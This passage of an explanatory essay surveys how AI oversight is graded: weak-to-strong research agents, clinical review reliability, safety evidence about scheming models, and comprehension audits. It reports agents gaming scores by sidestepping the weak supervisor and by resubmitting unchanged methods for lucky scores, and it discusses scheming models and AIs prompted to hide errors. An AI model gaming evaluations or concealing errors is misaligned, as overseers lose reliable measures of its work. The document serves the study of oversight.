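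AI agents have since become very good at raising this kind of score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on training a strong model with a weak model's labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a test of which chat responses people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by only half a point, within the noise.

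The agents also found ways to score well without using the weak supervisor. On the mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer to each problem was often correct. On the coding questions, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were more often right. A high PGR on either set would not have shown whether the supervisor's labels were useful, so Wen and colleagues used these questions only to test ideas found elsewhere.

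In August 2026, Chen and colleagues dropped the weak supervisor. Their agents designed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, and public benchmarks scored the results. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the closed fraction across several benchmarks, which is zero if even one benchmark does not improve. Their best methods also reduced the bad behaviour on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs for cheating, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. They chose these problems because benchmarks can measure them, and contrast them with scalable oversight, which they describe as hard to supervise. Their results show that AI agents can improve a model when a reliable grade exists, but not whether people could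 supply that grade for free-form work.

Trained-model grades also take a lot of compute, so McAleese and colleagues did not use them to choose CriticGPT's setting. Wen and colleagues reduced the compute needed by using models small enough to train in under two hours.

A company choosing between overseers for training should therefore first compare their hit and false-alarm rates, then measure those rates again on drafts from the trained model. If it has the resources, it should also grade the trained model, to catch cases where good verdicts led to bad behaviour. It needs to grade the team's edited memos only if it plans to train on them.

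### Deciding whether to deploy a model

A company that wants to use a model's work needs to know how good the finished product is and how much human effort went into it. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose reporting reliability, cost and the amount of human review together. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

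Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. In their design, a clinician reviews any answer below a chosen confidence level and the hospital accepts the rest without review. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × p + (1 − c) × v

Here c is the share of answers accepted without review, p is the share of those answers that are right, and v is the chance that a reviewed case ends up right. The cost per case is the cost of running the AI plus (1 − c) times the cost of a review.

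Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's confidence level on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5 percent. But to meet a reliability target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 on only 29.6 percent.

The difference comes from how well each system's confidence identified its wrong answers. To leave a margin for error, Chatrath and colleagues chose confidence levels at which reliability was at least 81 percent on the first half of the cases. If the confidence levels had carried no information, clinicians would have had to review roughly 48 percent of cases to reach 81 percent reliability. Both systems required less review than that, Sonnet 5 by a much larger margin. Neither the accuracy of the model alone nor the accuracy of the final answers would have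 shown this.

No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90 percent of reviewed cases would end up right. If 60 percent of the cases sent for review already had the right answer, clinicians would have to leave all of those alone and find and correct three-quarters of the wrong ones to reach 90 percent. The paper calculates the lowest value of v at which each system would still meet the target, and a hospital could test its own reviewers against that figure.

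The value of v also limits what review can do as models improve. With v at 90 percent, no confidence level in their data could raise the arrangement's reliability above 90 percent. Review helps only if clinicians are right more often than the model would have been on the same cases. If a stronger model were right on 95 percent of the answers it sent for review, the clinicians would lower accuracy. The design also can't catch confident wrong answers, because no clinician sees them.

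So for deployment, the artifact grade is the right starting point, but it needs a baseline, a count of reviews and a measured value of v.

### Evidence that a model is safe

With safety evidence, sometimes nobody can grade the finished work. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next model is safe. The final artifact is an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. The only direct way to check the estimate is to deploy the model where it could do serious harm and see what happens.

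Bowkis and colleagues call this kind of work a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one with no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether, although they had no evidence for it. Later experiments corrected them, but Bowkis and colleagues don't think safety research can rely on such corrections, because a company might deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

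Every individual verdict can be correct while the final estimate is wrong. Suppose ten studies each have a 50 percent chance of missing that a model is scheming. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 5 percent chance that it is false and misleads them all, the chance is about fifty times as high. A reviewer who checked each study separately might find nothing wrong with any of them. AI agents may make the problem worse, since copies of one model share their training and are likely to make similar mistakes.

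A polished safety report that reviewers have approved is therefore weak evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing overseers on questions where someone knows the answer. Researchers could use tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't, as in sandwiching, or finished research projects whose results came out after the AI's training data ends. They could also have one group prompt an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers, have another group look for the errors with AI help, and record which kinds got through. These tests mostly grade verdicts, but the research projects would also show whether a team reached the right conclusion. Even if overseers did well on these tests, they might do worse on the real assessment, where the errors could be different.

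*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes instead grading what the people in charge understand. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research or engineering, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it in a meeting much like a thesis examination, where they couldn't use AI. Together, they would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, though no one person would have to know everything. They would not have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry already understands.

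If they failed, they would have to stop work on that piece, and on any release that depended on it, until they could show that they understood it. A team with a pattern of failures would lose its permission to release anything. The paper argues that people are losing track of AI-written work because there is so much of it, well before the work becomes too difficult for experts to follow. An audit could detect this even if the code had no known faults and every reviewer had approved it.

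The proposal is untested, and passing an audit would not show that the work was correct. A team might explain an experiment perfectly and still share the AI's mistaken belief about what the experiment proves. People in the audit also only have to explain the work, not find or fix a planted error. The audit would work best alongside the tests that Bowkis and colleagues suggest, as a check that someone still understands the work well enough for their verdicts to be worth grading.

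### Can people still repair what they can judge?

The choice of grade matters most if people can still judge work that they can no longer repair. Ignoring false alarms, the share of the shortfall that a team closes is h × r, the hit rate times the repair rate. If overseers can fix every fault they catch, this share equals the hit rate, and both grades show the same trend. If the repair rate falls as models improve but the hit rate holds steady, a researcher who grades verdicts will conclude that oversight is keeping up, while one who grades finished work will conclude that it is failing.

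There is some reason to expect overseers to lose the ability to repair a model's work before they lose the ability to judge it. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and many oversight methods depend on this, as Burns and colleagues note. In Elasky and colleagues' study, a critic helped Gemini 3 Flash judge solutions to logic puzzles that Flash could seldom solve itself. An overseer in that position needs someone else to do the repairs, most obviously the stronger model. She says what is wrong, the model rewrites its answer, and she judges it again.

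The business owner and the lawyer in the comments on Cotra's proposal are an example of this. The lawyer, who plays the model, can repair almost anything the owner objects to. Their contract falls short of one by an owner who knows the law because the owner misses problems, not because the repair rate is low. Product designers who can't program have the same trouble with engineers.

Such a pair is probably weakest where the owner fails to object. She can tell that a delivery date is wrong. But she may accept a clause she doesn't understand that makes her pay for her supplier's mistakes, and she won't ask for a limit on her liability if she has never heard of one. Handing the repairs to a more capable partner leaves these faults in place. If models take over the repairs, the finished work will depend more on people's hit rate, the share of important faults they can still notice, including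 omissions, than on their skill at editing.

That is a guess about which ability people lose first, and the design with both grades could test it. Researchers would give the same organisers drafts from increasingly strong models and measure, for each model, how many faults the organisers catch, how many of those they can repair themselves, and how many the model repairs once the organisers point them out. None of the experiments described so far did this with the same people on free-form work.
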